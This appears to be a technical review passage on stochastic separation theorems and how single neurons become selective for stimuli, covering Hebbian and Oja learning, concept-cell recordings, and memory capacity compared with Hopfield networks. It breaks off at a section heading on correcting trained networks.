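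P(silent for all M) ≥ [1 − ½(1 − θ²/‖w‖²)^(n/2)]^M

The table gives this lower bound for M = 1,000 and θ = 0.5, with two lengths of the weight vector.

| Inputs n | ‖w‖ = 0.55 (plane at 0.91) | ‖w‖ = 1 (plane at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 50 | practically 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.9997 |

Twenty inputs are more than enough in one column but far too few in the other, although the threshold is 0.5 in both. The neuron does fail in the latter case, although the low lower bound alone does not prove it. At n = 20, the cap beyond 0.5 holds about 0.8% of the ball, so 1,000 background stimuli would include seven or eight that excite the neuron.

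The number of inputs needed therefore depends on how close the plane lies to the surface. By the formula, a 99% guarantee against 1,000 background stimuli takes 13 inputs with the plane at 0.91, 76 with the plane at 0.5 and about 2,150 with the plane at 0.1. The number of background stimuli matters much less. With the plane at 0.5, a thousand times as many stimuli would take only 48 more inputs, because each additional input shrinks the cap by the same factor.

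A tight threshold, however, can make the neuron miss even a slightly altered version of the relevant stimulus. With the plane at 0.91, the neuron does not respond to any stimulus more than 25 degrees from its weights. With the plane at 0.5, it responds to stimuli of length 1 up to 60 degrees away. Extra inputs can thus make the neuron more tolerant of alterations without making it less selective.

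The theorem also assumes that the neuron fires for its own stimulus. If ‖w‖ = 0.55, it fires only when the stimulus is longer than 0.91, and about 15% of random points in a 20-dimensional ball are shorter. Tyukin and colleagues solve this by giving neurons with shorter stimuli larger weights, so that the weighted sum is always slightly above θ. The larger weights move the plane towards the centre and enlarge the cap.

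With enough inputs, a neuron can be selective despite considerable errors in its weights and threshold. The second part of Theorem 1 covers every neuron whose weights lie within a distance D of the ideal ones (the stimulus scaled to length 1) and whose threshold is between D and 2D below the stimulus's length. For D = 0.1 and 1,000 background stimuli, the theorem's best lower bound on the probability of selectivity is about 0.26 with n = 20 inputs, but it exceeds 0.9999 with n = 100.

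### From one neuron to a whole set

Theorem 1 is one of the stochastic separation theorems, which show that a flat cut can separate a random point from a very large random set. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) presented the first of these, for points spread evenly in balls or ellipsoids and for points whose coordinates vary independently within fixed limits.

In two or three dimensions, this is impossible for most points of a large set. A point in the middle of a cloud has neighbours on all sides, so any line or plane that cuts it off also cuts off some of them. In high dimensions, almost every point is a corner of the cloud. For M random points in the unit ball, Gorban and Tyukin give a lower bound on the probability that a plane at distance r cuts off a given one from all the others:

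1 − rⁿ − ½(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2)

The term rⁿ is the chance that the point itself lies too close to the centre, a case that Theorem 1 excludes by assumption. The last term adds up the caps for the other points.

The same reasoning applies to all the points at once. In their 2018 review, Gorban and colleagues give the example of 2.7 million random points in 100 dimensions, with r = 1/√2. There are about 7.3 trillion ordered pairs of points. For each pair, the probability that the second point falls in the first point's cap is at most ½ × 2⁻⁵⁰, so the probability that this happens for any pair is at most about 0.3%. With a probability above 99%, each of the 2.7 million points can therefore have a neuron that fires for it and for none of the others.

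### Simulated neurons

Tyukin and colleagues tested the prediction with 1,000 random stimuli and 1,000 neurons, one for each stimulus. Each neuron had a threshold of 0.5, and its weights pointed towards its own stimulus with a margin of 0.05. They drew one set of stimuli from the unit ball and another from a cube, where each input varies independently between −1 and 1. They repeated the procedure ten times for each number of inputs and counted the selective neurons. With fewer than six inputs, the neurons also responded to stimuli other than their own. The share of selective neurons rose steeply between 10 and 20 inputs, and beyond 20 practically all were selective.

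Theorem 1 does not cover the cube. Gorban and Tyukin prove a separate theorem for independent inputs, but its guarantee is very weak. For a uniform cube and 1,000 stimuli, their formula needs about 3,600 inputs to reach 99%, whereas about 20 were enough in the simulation. Later work improved the bounds considerably, but these formulas give a number of inputs that is sufficient to make separation likely, which can be far more than the minimum needed.

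The team also used color images of 30 by 38 pixels, each a list of 3,420 numbers. They set the weights of each of three neurons to match a different image, chose the thresholds at random and allowed no learning. Each neuron responded to its own image and did not respond to any other in a collection of 1,000. This is encouraging because photographs are not random points in a ball, but three neurons are too few to show how often the method fails.

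In all these tests, the experimenters used the relevant stimulus to set the weights. The results therefore show that selective neurons exist and are easy to specify, but not that training produces them. (Two further theorems in the paper concern neurons that respond to several stimuli and neurons that learn.) In the trained network AlexNet, each unit in layer fc7 receives 4,096 inputs, far more than the examples above require, yet none of those tested was localist. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns a single photograph rather than the whole class of Monarch butterflies. It does show, however, that a large number of inputs is not enough to explain why a trained unit is selective.

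### Stimuli that are neither even nor independent

The mathematician Věra Kůrková objected that real data are neither independent nor evenly spread. Geoffrey Hinton similarly told Gorban in private that real distributions are "extremely non-random". Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2019), in *Symphony of high-dimensional brain*, accept that the gap between theory and practice is a problem, but reply that separation doesn't depend on the data being independent or evenly spread. It mainly requires that no region with a very small volume contain a large share of the data.

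Their argument uses a simple test called Fisher separability, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. First they shift the data so that the average is at the origin, and rescale them so that they vary about equally in every direction. A stimulus x is then Fisher-separable from a stimulus y if

(x, y) ≤ α(x, x)

where the brackets stand for the inner product and α is a number below 1. In terms of the model neuron, the weights are simply a copy of x and the threshold is α times its squared length. Nobody has to search for the weights.

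For a given y, the stimuli x that fail the test form a ball of radius ‖y‖/(2α). With α = 0.8 and y in the unit ball, that radius is at most 0.625, so the failing ball fills at most 0.625ⁿ of the unit ball's volume in n dimensions. In 30 dimensions, 1,000 such balls together fill less than 0.1% of it. The relevant stimulus has to come from a spread-out distribution, but the background stimuli can be clustered and interdependent to any degree.

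That distribution can be quite uneven. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in 100 dimensions where some regions are up to 37,600 times as dense as they would be under a uniform distribution. A random stimulus can still be separated from any 68 trillion others with 99% probability.

Other results replace the ball with different distributions. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) covers mixtures of several bell-shaped distributions, data points that each come from a different distribution, and some cases in which the points depend on one another. These results guarantee separation for fewer stimuli. For a broad class of single-peaked distributions with heavier tails than the bell curve, the guarantee in the 2018 review holds only for sets whose size grows exponentially with √n instead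 of n.

These results show that the theorems do not need perfectly even, independent data, but they do not establish that real data meet the remaining condition. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, acknowledge that large real datasets sometimes violate it. Photographs of everyday objects probably violate it, because most arrangements of pixels look like noise and recognisable pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

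One remedy is to divide the data into clusters first. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommends finding the clusters, assigning each new stimulus to one, and then separating stimuli within each cluster, measured from that cluster's centre. It reports from experience that this works much better than direct separation when the clusters are pronounced. But the single neuron cannot assign stimuli to clusters, so something else must do that first.

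### How many dimensions real data have

The n in the theorems is the effective dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs. If every stimulus lies on one straight line in a 1,000-dimensional space, a neuron with 1,000 inputs can separate them no better than a neuron with one. Gorban and colleagues therefore use separability to measure dimension. They count how often pairs of data points fail the Fisher test, then find the dimension of the sphere that would give the same failure rate if points were spread evenly over its surface.

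Their 2018 review reports such a measurement for 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. FaceNet, a neural network for recognising faces, turned each photograph into 128 numbers. Almost all of the variation lay in 63 directions, and the researchers kept 57 of them. After they rescaled the data and gave every point a length of 1, the photographs failed the test about as often as random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions when α = 0.8, and in 14 dimensions when α = 0.9. The effective dimension of the data was therefore about one eighth of the original 128.

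The 2020 review gives the number of random points on a sphere that are all separable from a given point with 99% probability, at α = 0.8. It also gives the size of the largest set in which every point is separable from every other.

| Dimension | Points separable from a given point | Points all separable from one another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,430 | 37 |
| 30 | 294,000 | 542 |
| 50 | 10 billion | 102,000 |
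| 80 | 60,000 trillion | 245 million |

At 16 dimensions, the same formula allows only about 165 points in the first column. At this threshold, we would not expect a neuron that reads FaceNet's output to single out one photograph from thousands, and 29% of the photographs were in fact inseparable from at least one other.

In the brain, too, the number of connections to a neuron sets only an upper limit on the dimension of its input. According to the 2020 review, a pyramidal cell in the rat hippocampus can receive some 30,000 excitatory inputs. The reviewers expect the number of effective connections to be smaller by several orders of magnitude, but argue that a few dozen would be enough. That is true only if those inputs vary independently enough to provide a few dozen dimensions.

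High dimension alone also does not guarantee that two classes can be separated. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1. The best flat cut between them lies halfway between the centres. In 1,000 dimensions, this cut misclassifies fewer than one point in 100,000 if the centres are 0.3 apart, but about 38% of points if they are 0.02 apart, compared with 50% for guessing. If the centres are at least 2 apart, the balls do not overlap and a single dimension is enough.

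Sutton and colleagues therefore define dimension by the chance that a random pair of points is inseparable. In a dataset of dimension 10, for example, that chance is 1 in 2,048. They define a relative dimension for two classes in the same way, with one point from each. This removes the exceptions because high-dimensional data are now separable by definition, but high dimension then explains much less about why data are separable. Researchers have to measure how separable a dataset is to find out whether its dimension is high in this sense.

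### From one picture to a whole concept

The theorems are about selectivity, but a concept cell such as the Jennifer Aniston neuron is also invariant, meaning it responds to its concept in many forms. A neuron that fires for a single point is not invariant.

Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues take a step towards invariance by replacing each point with a small ball that contains all versions of one stimulus. The neuron must respond to the whole of one ball and to no part of the others, which is much harder. In 100 dimensions, with α = 0.9 and the same allowance for uneven density as before, the guarantee covers about 9 × 10¹⁸ points but only 93,000 balls of radius 0.1. In 50 dimensions, it covers 30 balls. The number of balls grows exponentially with dimension, which eventually makes up for the loss, but only if all versions of a stimulus lie close together. Front and side views of one face may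 differ far more in their pixels than front views of two different faces, and a photograph and a written name have almost no pixels in common.

*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (Zhang, 2026) treats larger variations. As an object turns or moves, a layer's responses trace out a curved surface, or manifold, with few dimensions of its own. Zhang considers two such clouds of responses with different centres and assumes that the total variation within each stays limited however many inputs the neuron has. Each cloud's projection onto a random direction then shrinks towards its centre as inputs are added. Zhang proves that a flat cut separates the two clouds with high probability if the direction meets a further condition.

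If the distance between the centres stays fixed, their separation along a random direction shrinks as fast as the clouds do, so extra inputs bring no advantage on their own. The neuron needs a direction along which the two objects differ and each object varies little. Zhang also assumes that the inputs vary independently for each object, but when a head turns, many inputs change together, which is why the responses form a low-dimensional surface. The theorem describes what a good representation would make possible but does not explain how a network obtains one.

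At α = 0.8, 3,826 of the face photographs were inseparable from at least one other photograph, but only 37 were inseparable from a photograph of somebody else. A neuron with one picture of a person as its weights would therefore often respond to other pictures of the same person and very rarely to a stranger, which is useful for recognising people. But FaceNet's designers had trained it to place photographs of the same person close together and those of different people far apart, so most of the invariance was already present in the neuron's inputs. In the 2018 review, Gorban and colleagues similarly expect a strongly connected network to extract the features and simple, separate neurons to pick out the concepts. They know of no way for separate neurons to extract the features.

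## How a single neuron learns new stimuli from few exposures

In the simulations described so far, researchers set the weights of each selective neuron by hand. A neuron in the brain has to learn its weights from experience, and recordings from human patients suggest this can take only a few minutes.

### Neurons that pick up a second picture

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobes of 14 people with epilepsy. They first showed each patient about 105 pictures, six times each, to find neurons that responded to some. They then chose three to eight pairs of pictures, each with a person (or animal) and a landmark, where some neuron responded to one picture but not the other. For each pair, they made a composite photograph with the person standing in front of the landmark. The patients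 saw the composites and then the separate pictures, typically in about 15 rounds, and after each round they had to match every face with its landmark. The whole experiment took 25 to 30 minutes.

One neuron in the hippocampus fired at 13.1 spikes per second when the patient saw a picture of a family member and at 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, which was about its resting rate. The patient learned to associate the two after seeing a composite picture of them once. Afterward, the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes per second for the Eiffel Tower alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so growing familiarity with the pictures does not explain the change.

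The electrodes yielded 613 signals, 175 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons. Before learning, 51 of the signals responded to at least one picture. Of these, 21 came to respond to the paired picture as well, and their response to it increased more than their responses to the other pictures. Chance would produce two or three such signals. The patients needed 2.9 rounds on average to learn a pair (the median was 2), and the neurons' responses to the new picture rose abruptly at about the same time. Of the 562 signals that had not responded to any picture before learning, only 12 began to respond, fewer than the 28 that chance would produce.

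It is less certain that the connections of the recorded neurons changed. In 8 of the 21 cases, the response to the new picture started later than the response to the old one. In those cases, the landmark may have reminded the patient of the person, and the neuron may have responded to the memory. In the other 13 cases the delays were similar, which fits a change in the neuron's connections better. The experiment also could not show whether the new responses lasted for days.

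### Hebbian learning and runaway weights

Most models of such learning start from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 idea that a connection becomes stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the rule adds η × input × response to each weight, where η is the learning rate. The rule is local, since each connection needs only the activity at its own two ends. But, as *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out, it lets the weights grow without limit.

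For example, suppose a neuron's response is the weighted sum of its inputs, the stimulus has length 1 and η is 0.1. Each showing then increases the response by 10%, so after 100 showings it is almost 14,000 times as large. If the threshold is fixed, this growth also destroys selectivity, because it moves the neuron's cutting plane towards the centre until the neuron fires for nearly half of all possible stimuli.

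In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks the weights as they grow. Tyukin and colleagues use a modified version of Oja's rule:

dw/dt = α v y (s − y w)

Here s is the stimulus, and y is the weighted sum before the neuron applies its threshold. The response v is positive if y exceeds θ and zero otherwise. The constant α sets the speed of learning.

Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms. The first, αvys, is Hebbian and moves the weights towards the stimulus. The second, −αvy²w, shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The two terms balance when the weight vector has length 1, because

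d‖w‖²/dt = 2αvy²(1 − ‖w‖²)

is positive for shorter vectors and negative for longer ones. The factor v, which Oja's original rule lacks, prevents any change while the neuron is silent. Background stimuli that do not make the neuron fire therefore leave its weights alone.

### What happens when one stimulus keeps returning

Suppose the neuron repeatedly receives a stimulus x. Its weights can be split into a part that points along the stimulus, with size p, and a part q that is perpendicular to it. The weighted sum is then p‖x‖, since q contributes nothing, and the rule becomes two equations:

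dp/dt = α‖x‖² v p(1 − p²)

dq/dt = −α‖x‖² v p² q

If θ is below ‖x‖ and the neuron fires for x at the start, p tends to 1, because the first equation raises p when it is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 1. The neuron keeps firing, so the second equation shrinks q to zero. The weights lose everything else they contained and become a copy of the stimulus scaled to length 1.

If θ is at least ‖x‖, the neuron can fire only while p is above 1. The rule then lowers p towards θ/‖x‖, where the response fades to zero and learning stops, possibly before q has vanished. If the neuron does not fire for x at the start, v is zero and the neuron learns nothing.

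### One neuron for several unrelated stimuli

A neuron can respond to two stimuli that may have nothing in common, such as a relative and the Eiffel Tower. Tyukin and colleagues show (Theorem 2) that a single hyperplane is enough as the neuron's decision boundary if its weights point towards the average of the stimuli.

The difficulty is that the average lies far from each of them. Two perpendicular stimuli of length 1 are both 45 degrees from their average, so with weights of length 1 each produces a weighted sum of 0.71. For m such stimuli, the sum is 1/√m, which is 0.45 for five and 0.29 for twelve. The threshold must be lower than this, but a lower threshold also admits more of the background. The theorem's exact upper limit for the threshold is

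θ* = [(1 − ε)³ − δ(m − 1)] / √(m(1 − ε)[1 − ε + δ(m − 1)])

where ε allows for stimuli slightly shorter than 1 and δ for stimuli that are not quite perpendicular. When both are zero, θ* is 1/√m.

As in Theorem 1, all stimuli are independent random points in the unit ball. If the weights are within a distance D of the ideal ones and θ is at most θ* − D, the neuron fires for all m relevant stimuli and for none of M background stimuli with a probability of at least

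[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]^m × ∏[1 − d(1 − δ²)^(n/2)] × [1 − ½(1 − θ²/(1 + D)²)^(n/2)]^M

where the product in the middle runs over d from 1 to m − 1. The first factor covers the chance that the relevant stimuli are long enough, the second the chance that they are nearly perpendicular, and the third the chance that the background stays below the threshold.

In simulations with 1,000 background stimuli, a neuron needed about 20 inputs to be reliably selective for one relevant stimulus, about 120 for two and more than 400 for five. These numbers depend partly on a cautious choice of threshold. For two stimuli, the simulation settings put the threshold at about 0.28, although the stimuli's weighted sums are around 0.71. According to the third factor, a neuron needs about 270 inputs for a 99% chance of not responding to any background stimulus at a threshold of 0.28, but 76 at 0.5. Tyukin and colleagues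 found that other thresholds work with far fewer inputs. They also note that the task becomes easier if the relevant stimuli resemble one another, as pictures of one person might.

### Learning by association

In Theorem 3, the neuron initially responds to one of the m relevant stimuli and to nothing else. During a learning phase, all m arrive together, and the neuron receives their sum. As long as the sum keeps making the neuron fire, the learning rule turns the weights towards the sum, as it would for a single stimulus. The sum points in the same direction as the average, so the weights approach those that Theorem 2 requires. After enough time, the neuron responds to each of the m stimuli when it is presented alone, and the background stays below the threshold with the same probability as before.

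The team simulated this with 400 inputs, 500 background stimuli and α = 1. With two relevant stimuli, the new one crossed the threshold at about time 2 and stayed above it. The neuron also learned groups of four and twelve, but the gap between the threshold and the strongest background stimuli shrank.

With the settings used in these three runs, the formula guarantees success with a probability of at least 96% for two stimuli and 84% for four, but it gives no guarantee for twelve. With twelve stimuli, the threshold is only about 0.115. A random point in a 400-dimensional ball exceeds it about 1% of the time, so about five of the 500 background stimuli should make the neuron fire. Tyukin and colleagues report that none did, which is surprising if the stimuli were spread as the theorem assumes.

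A silent neuron cannot learn under the model's rule. This matches the patient recordings, in which almost all the new responses appeared in neurons that already responded to something. However, Tyukin and colleagues built this condition into the rule, so it is not an independent prediction.

### What separate showings do

*Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, by Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020), drops the requirement that each neuron start with one known stimulus. The weights are random at first, and the threshold is low enough for each neuron to respond to many stimuli. The learning rule is similar, except that the weight vector settles at an adjustable length β instead of 1. The neuron forgets its stimulus if β is too small and never becomes selective if β is too large.

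In one simulation, neurons with 30 inputs received 400 stimuli one at a time. Each neuron responded to about 25 stimuli at the start and to exactly one by time 80. Each response moves a neuron's weights towards the current stimulus and weakens its response to the others, until it responds to only one. Which stimulus remains is random, so many neurons may end up responding to the same one.

To form associations, Calvo Tapia and colleagues therefore added a second layer, where signals from successive stimuli overlap in time. They tested the network on sound waves of eight musical notes, each with eight phases. Two waves of the same note can be opposites and cancel when added, so a neuron that receives the raw waves cannot associate them by summing them. After learning, about 85% of the 3,200 neurons in the first layer responded to a single wave, and all 1,600 in the second layer responded to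 a single note regardless of phase. The drawback is that, for a given β, the number of inputs a second-layer neuron needs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli it associates.

The narrowing in the first layer reveals a problem for Theorem 3. A neuron that has learned to associate stimuli shown together can lose the association when they are shown separately. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 0.28 has learned two perpendicular stimuli of length 1 and then receives only the first. Its response to the second depends on the part of its weights perpendicular to the first, which the rule shrinks. With v = y − θ, solving the equations shows that the neuron stops responding to the second stimulus after 2.1/α units of time. Learning the second stimulus takes 0.36/α units of joint exposure if the weights start out pointing exactly at the first. A larger α speeds up both processes equally.

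At the end of the 2015 experiment, the patients saw all the pictures separately again, and the 21 signals still showed a larger response to the new picture than before learning. This is easier to explain with the model if learning slows down after the pairing, but the rule does not produce such a slowdown.

### How many exposures are enough

Gorban and Tyukin write that Hebbian plasticity ensures "rapid acquisition" of selective responses, but Theorem 3 does not establish that the acquisition is rapid. It states only that the neuron will have learned after some time, without bounding that time, and the researchers choose α freely.

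For a stimulus of length 1, a threshold of 0.5 and v = y − θ, the equation for p gives a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 in 7.0/α units of time. If each showing lasts one unit, that is seven showings with α = 1 and one showing with α = 7. A neuron that starts just above the threshold, at p = 0.501, needs 17.4/α units to reach 0.95. The time grows without limit as the starting point approaches the threshold, so no single bound covers every neuron that responds to its stimulus. Calvo Tapia and colleagues likewise prove only that the weights eventually converge.

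Other researchers have derived explicit bounds. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, study concepts made of k parts, some of which may be concepts themselves. For each showing, a winner-take-all mechanism selects the neuron with the largest weighted sum, and only that neuron learns, by Oja's rule. No neuron has to know the concept in advance, but the network must learn the parts before the whole. With their learning rate of 1/(4k), the number of showings that is certain to be enough is

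(16/3)(L + 1) log k + 12/ε + b log k / log(16/5)

where L is the number of levels in the hierarchy, ε measures how far apart the standards for accepting and rejecting a concept are, and b controls how small the irrelevant weights become. Take a concept with ten parts on a single level, which the neuron must recognise when eight are present and reject when five or fewer are. The formula gives about 100 showings, far more than the two or three rounds that the patients needed.

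That guarantee requires every showing to be complete. If each one includes a random 80% of the parts, a second theorem applies, and its bound for the same concept exceeds 10¹⁴ showings. Real learning could be much faster, since the proof must allow for very unlikely sequences. But incomplete showings do call for slower learning, because a neuron that learns quickly also forgets quickly. A run of showings that happen to lack the same part can erase that part from what the neuron has learned, so Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn use a much lower learning rate in this case.

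Bounds for models with individual spikes are also very loose. In *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025) consider an output neuron that strengthens a connection whenever a spike from that input triggers one of its own. They prove that the input that triggers the largest share of output spikes at the start eventually triggers nearly all of them. The theorem applies only if one input starts with a lead. Suppose there are three inputs with initial shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the noise is as strong as in their simulations. The theorem then requires nearly 100 billion output spikes, at a learning rate below one hundred-millionth, to guarantee with 95% probability that the leading input reaches a share of 95%. The simulations ran for 2,000 updates at a rate of 0.01.

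The starting point matters even more when a neuron has to discover a pattern hidden in mixed signals. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, analyses a Hebbian neuron with N inputs, each of which mixes K rarely active hidden features. Random starting weights overlap with even the closest feature by only about √(2 log K / N), which is 0.30 for 100 inputs and 100 features, and 0.04 for 10,000 of each. Learning is extremely slow at small overlaps because the signal that guides the weights shrinks with the square or the cube of the overlap. Even with the best learning rate at every step, learning time grows as N²/log K for features with skewed distributions and N³/(log K)² for symmetric ones. If the number of inputs and the number of features both increase from 100 to 1,000, learning takes about 67 times longer for skewed features and 440 times longer for symmetric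 ones.

High dimension therefore helps a neuron that already responds to its stimulus but hinders one that has to find a feature from a random start. Theorem 3 assumes that the neuron already responds to one of the stimuli, which removes the slowest part of the task. Calvo Tapia and colleagues avoid that part by showing each stimulus separately and setting the threshold so low that the neurons respond from the beginning.

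A neuron can learn from a single exposure when a teacher supplies the correct answer. *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (2021) proves that the plain Hebb rule, applied once to each training example, can produce the desired outputs for a broad class of random high-dimensional data. The rule multiplies each input by the desired response instead of the neuron's own, so the neuron does not have to respond beforehand, and the weights have no time to grow uncontrollably. Gorban and colleagues similarly calculate weights in one step to correct errors in trained networks.

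To recognise new examples of a class after seeing only a few, the neuron also needs inputs in which the class is clustered. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) states this as the hypothesis that a limited number of balls, none containing the origin, can cover the class in the network's internal representation. If this holds, the few new examples only have to show where the class lies in that representation.

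Hebbian learning does not always help, even with good inputs. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) added Hebbian connections that change while the network processes the examples to three image-recognition transformers. The networks had to sort written characters into five classes after seeing between one and ten examples of each. Two of the three did worse than the same networks without the Hebbian connections at every number of examples. The gap was largest with one example per class, at 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points, and fell to 1.7 and 2.0 points with ten. The third, which had Hebbian connections only in its final stage, reached 96.2% accuracy with one example per class, but its gains over the ordinary version were small and inconsistent. The experiment used whole layers rather than single neurons, so it does not test Theorem 3.

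## Small groups of selective neurons as memories and error correctors

A selective neuron can signal that one stimulus has appeared. A memory has to cover thousands of stimuli, so it needs many such neurons and a way of reading their outputs. Engineers have also added selective neurons to existing networks to detect and correct the networks' mistakes.

### Many neurons reading one signal

In their 2018 review, Gorban and colleagues model a memory as an ensemble of unconnected neurons that all receive the same preprocessed signal. Whether each neuron fires depends only on that signal and the neuron's own weights and threshold. The anatomy of the hippocampus suggested this design. Each cell in region CA3 has a branching fibre that contacts many cells in the neighbouring region CA1, so a whole population in CA1 can receive the same pattern almost simultaneously. According to Tyukin and colleagues,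 CA1 has about 14 million of these receiving cells in humans, 1.3 million in monkeys and 390,000 in rats.

A recorded neuron can respond to more than one item. One that responded to Luke Skywalker, for example, also responded to Yoda. Identifying the item therefore requires combining the responses of several neurons, whereas a single neuron would be enough if each stood for only one item. Suppose neuron A responds to Luke and Yoda, and neuron B to Luke and Leia. If both fire, the item is probably Luke.

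A few selective neurons can be enough to identify one item among thousands if their preferences are unrelated. If each neuron responds to 1% of 10,000 items, one active neuron leaves 100 candidates, a second leaves the right item and about one wrong one, and a third usually removes the wrong one. Luke and Yoda come from the same films and may have many neurons in common, so telling them apart takes more. Items that appear together can also be confused with a different item, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. If one neuron responds to Luke and Yoda and another to Luke and Leia, both fire when Yoda and Leia appear together, just as they do for Luke alone. Gorban and colleagues cite recordings in which a small number of neurons was usually enough to identify a person, but their model does not include a mechanism that identifies the person from the neurons' activity.

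Neurons that serve several items need many more inputs. Gorban and colleagues find that, for unrelated items, the number of items one neuron can serve grows in proportion to its number of inputs, n. The number it can learn by association grows only as √n if the thresholds stay fixed. They estimate that a neuron whose weights point towards the average of 50 unrelated items, with a threshold at half its typical response to them, needs about 5,000 inputs to ignore 10,000 other items with 99% probability.

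Recordings from patients suggest that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 things. A few dozen independent inputs may be enough for a neuron that responds to one item, but a neuron that responds to 50 would need far more unless the items closely resembled one another. Gorban and colleagues mention a more radical objection in their 2020 review, from C. van Leeuwen, who holds that neither high-dimensional linear models nor low-dimensional nonlinear ones have a serious relation to the brain.

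### How many items an ensemble can hold

Tyukin and colleagues define an ensemble's memory capacity with reliability φ. It is the largest number of items for which each item has a neuron that responds to it and, with probability φ, to none of the others. For items spread evenly through the unit ball, they prove that this number M satisfies

M > −ln(φ)(2e^(αn) − 1), where α = ln[‖w‖/√(‖w‖² − θ²)]

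The bound follows from their Theorem 1, by which the neuron ignores M items with probability at least (1 − z)^M, where z = ½(1 − θ²/‖w‖²)^(n/2). This probability stays above φ as long as M is at most −ln(φ)(1/z − 1). Substituting 1/z = 2e^(αn) gives the formula above.

The reliability applies to one neuron at a time. The table compares the formula with a stricter standard, which requires a 95% chance that no neuron in the ensemble ever responds to a wrong item. Both columns assume ‖w‖ = 1 and θ = 0.5, and the second sums the bound z over all pairs of items.

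| Inputs n | Items, if each neuron is 95% reliable | Items, if the whole ensemble is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 136 | 12 |
| 100 | 181,000 | 420 |
| 150 | 241 million | 15,300 |

With 181,000 items and 100 inputs, up to about 9,000 of the neurons may respond to items other than their own. But each item evokes a wrong response from only 0.05 neurons on average, so about 19 items in 20 activate only the right neuron. A system that reads the neurons' output can therefore use the larger capacity if it can tolerate occasional errors.

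Each neuron stores only one item, although the number of other items it can tell apart from that one grows exponentially. An ensemble for 181,000 items therefore needs 181,000 neurons, with 18.1 million weights in total. If human CA1 worked this way, its 14 million cells could store at most 14 million items, and fewer if each item used several cells.

Tyukin and colleagues also simulated the capacity and found exponential growth for stimuli from both a ball and a cube. By their description, they kept enlarging the set of stimuli as long as fewer than 5% of the neurons responded to a single stimulus. In an ensemble of 1,000 neurons, almost 50 could then respond to the same stimulus, a much looser standard than the one in the formula. The simulation supports the exponential trend, but its values do not directly measure the capacity that the formula describes.

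The definition also requires each neuron to respond to slightly altered versions of its item. The formula assumes these alterations are negligibly small, so it does not cover items that vary a lot, such as a person photographed from many angles.

### Memories spread across a whole network

The best-known alternative is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and every unit is connected to every other. A stored memory is a pattern over all N units. The weight between two units is the product of their values, summed over all stored patterns and divided by N. Recall starts from an incomplete or damaged pattern. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values until nothing changes, and the network usually settles into the nearest stored pattern.

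All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere. When a network of N units is in one of P stored random patterns, each unit's weighted sum is its correct value plus a random error of typical size √(P/N). With 100 units and 14 patterns, the typical error is about 0.37, enough to flip each unit about 0.4% of the time. Beyond roughly 0.14N patterns, the flipped units cause further flips, and recall fails for nearly all the patterns at once.

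A Hopfield network of 100 units can thus store about 14 patterns, while an ensemble with 100 inputs can distinguish 181,000 items. But the ensemble uses 18.1 million weights and the Hopfield network has only 4,950 separate connections, so the ensemble stores only about three to four times as many items per connection. The Hopfield network can also restore the missing parts of a pattern, which the ensemble cannot do. A selective neuron only signals that its item is present, and it would need outgoing connections to reproduce the item.

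Modern versions, which Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, have a far higher capacity. They compare the current state x with every stored pattern and exaggerate the differences between good and poor matches. In one version with continuous values, the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, in which pattern m has the weight

exp(β xₘ·x) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x)

Here xₘ·x is the inner product of pattern m with the current state, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. With exponential functions like this one, the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with N. A network that computes this rule can be built with one hidden unit per stored pattern, so it has the same drawback as the ensemble. When β is large, a single hidden unit determines the result, much like a selective neuron. The main differences are that the hidden units compete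 and that their outgoing connections rebuild the pattern.

These designs also respond differently to damage. In an ensemble with one neuron per item, losing a neuron erases its item and leaves the rest intact. With three neurons per item, a random loss of 10% of all neurons erases only about one item in 1,000. In a lightly loaded Hopfield network, losing 10% of the units slightly weakens every memory but erases none. In the modern version, losing a hidden unit erases one pattern, as in the ensemble. However, an ensemble tolerates the loss of inputs well. If a neuron loses a tenth of its inputs, its response to its own item falls from about 1 to about 0.9, which is still well above a threshold of 0.5.

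Adding memories is easier in an ensemble, because a new neuron does not change the old ones. The new item is just one more stimulus to which they might respond by mistake. The advantage is smaller if an existing neuron has to learn the new item by association. Gorban and colleagues point out that the neuron may respond to irrelevant stimuli while its weights move from the old item to the average of the old and the new.

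The separation that prevents interference also limits generalisation, as in any localist code. In a Hopfield network, similar patterns strengthen the same connections, so the network can learn what they have in common, but it may then confuse them or settle into a mixture that was never stored. Neither of these simple designs learns general features as a deep network does.

### Correcting a trained network with one neuron

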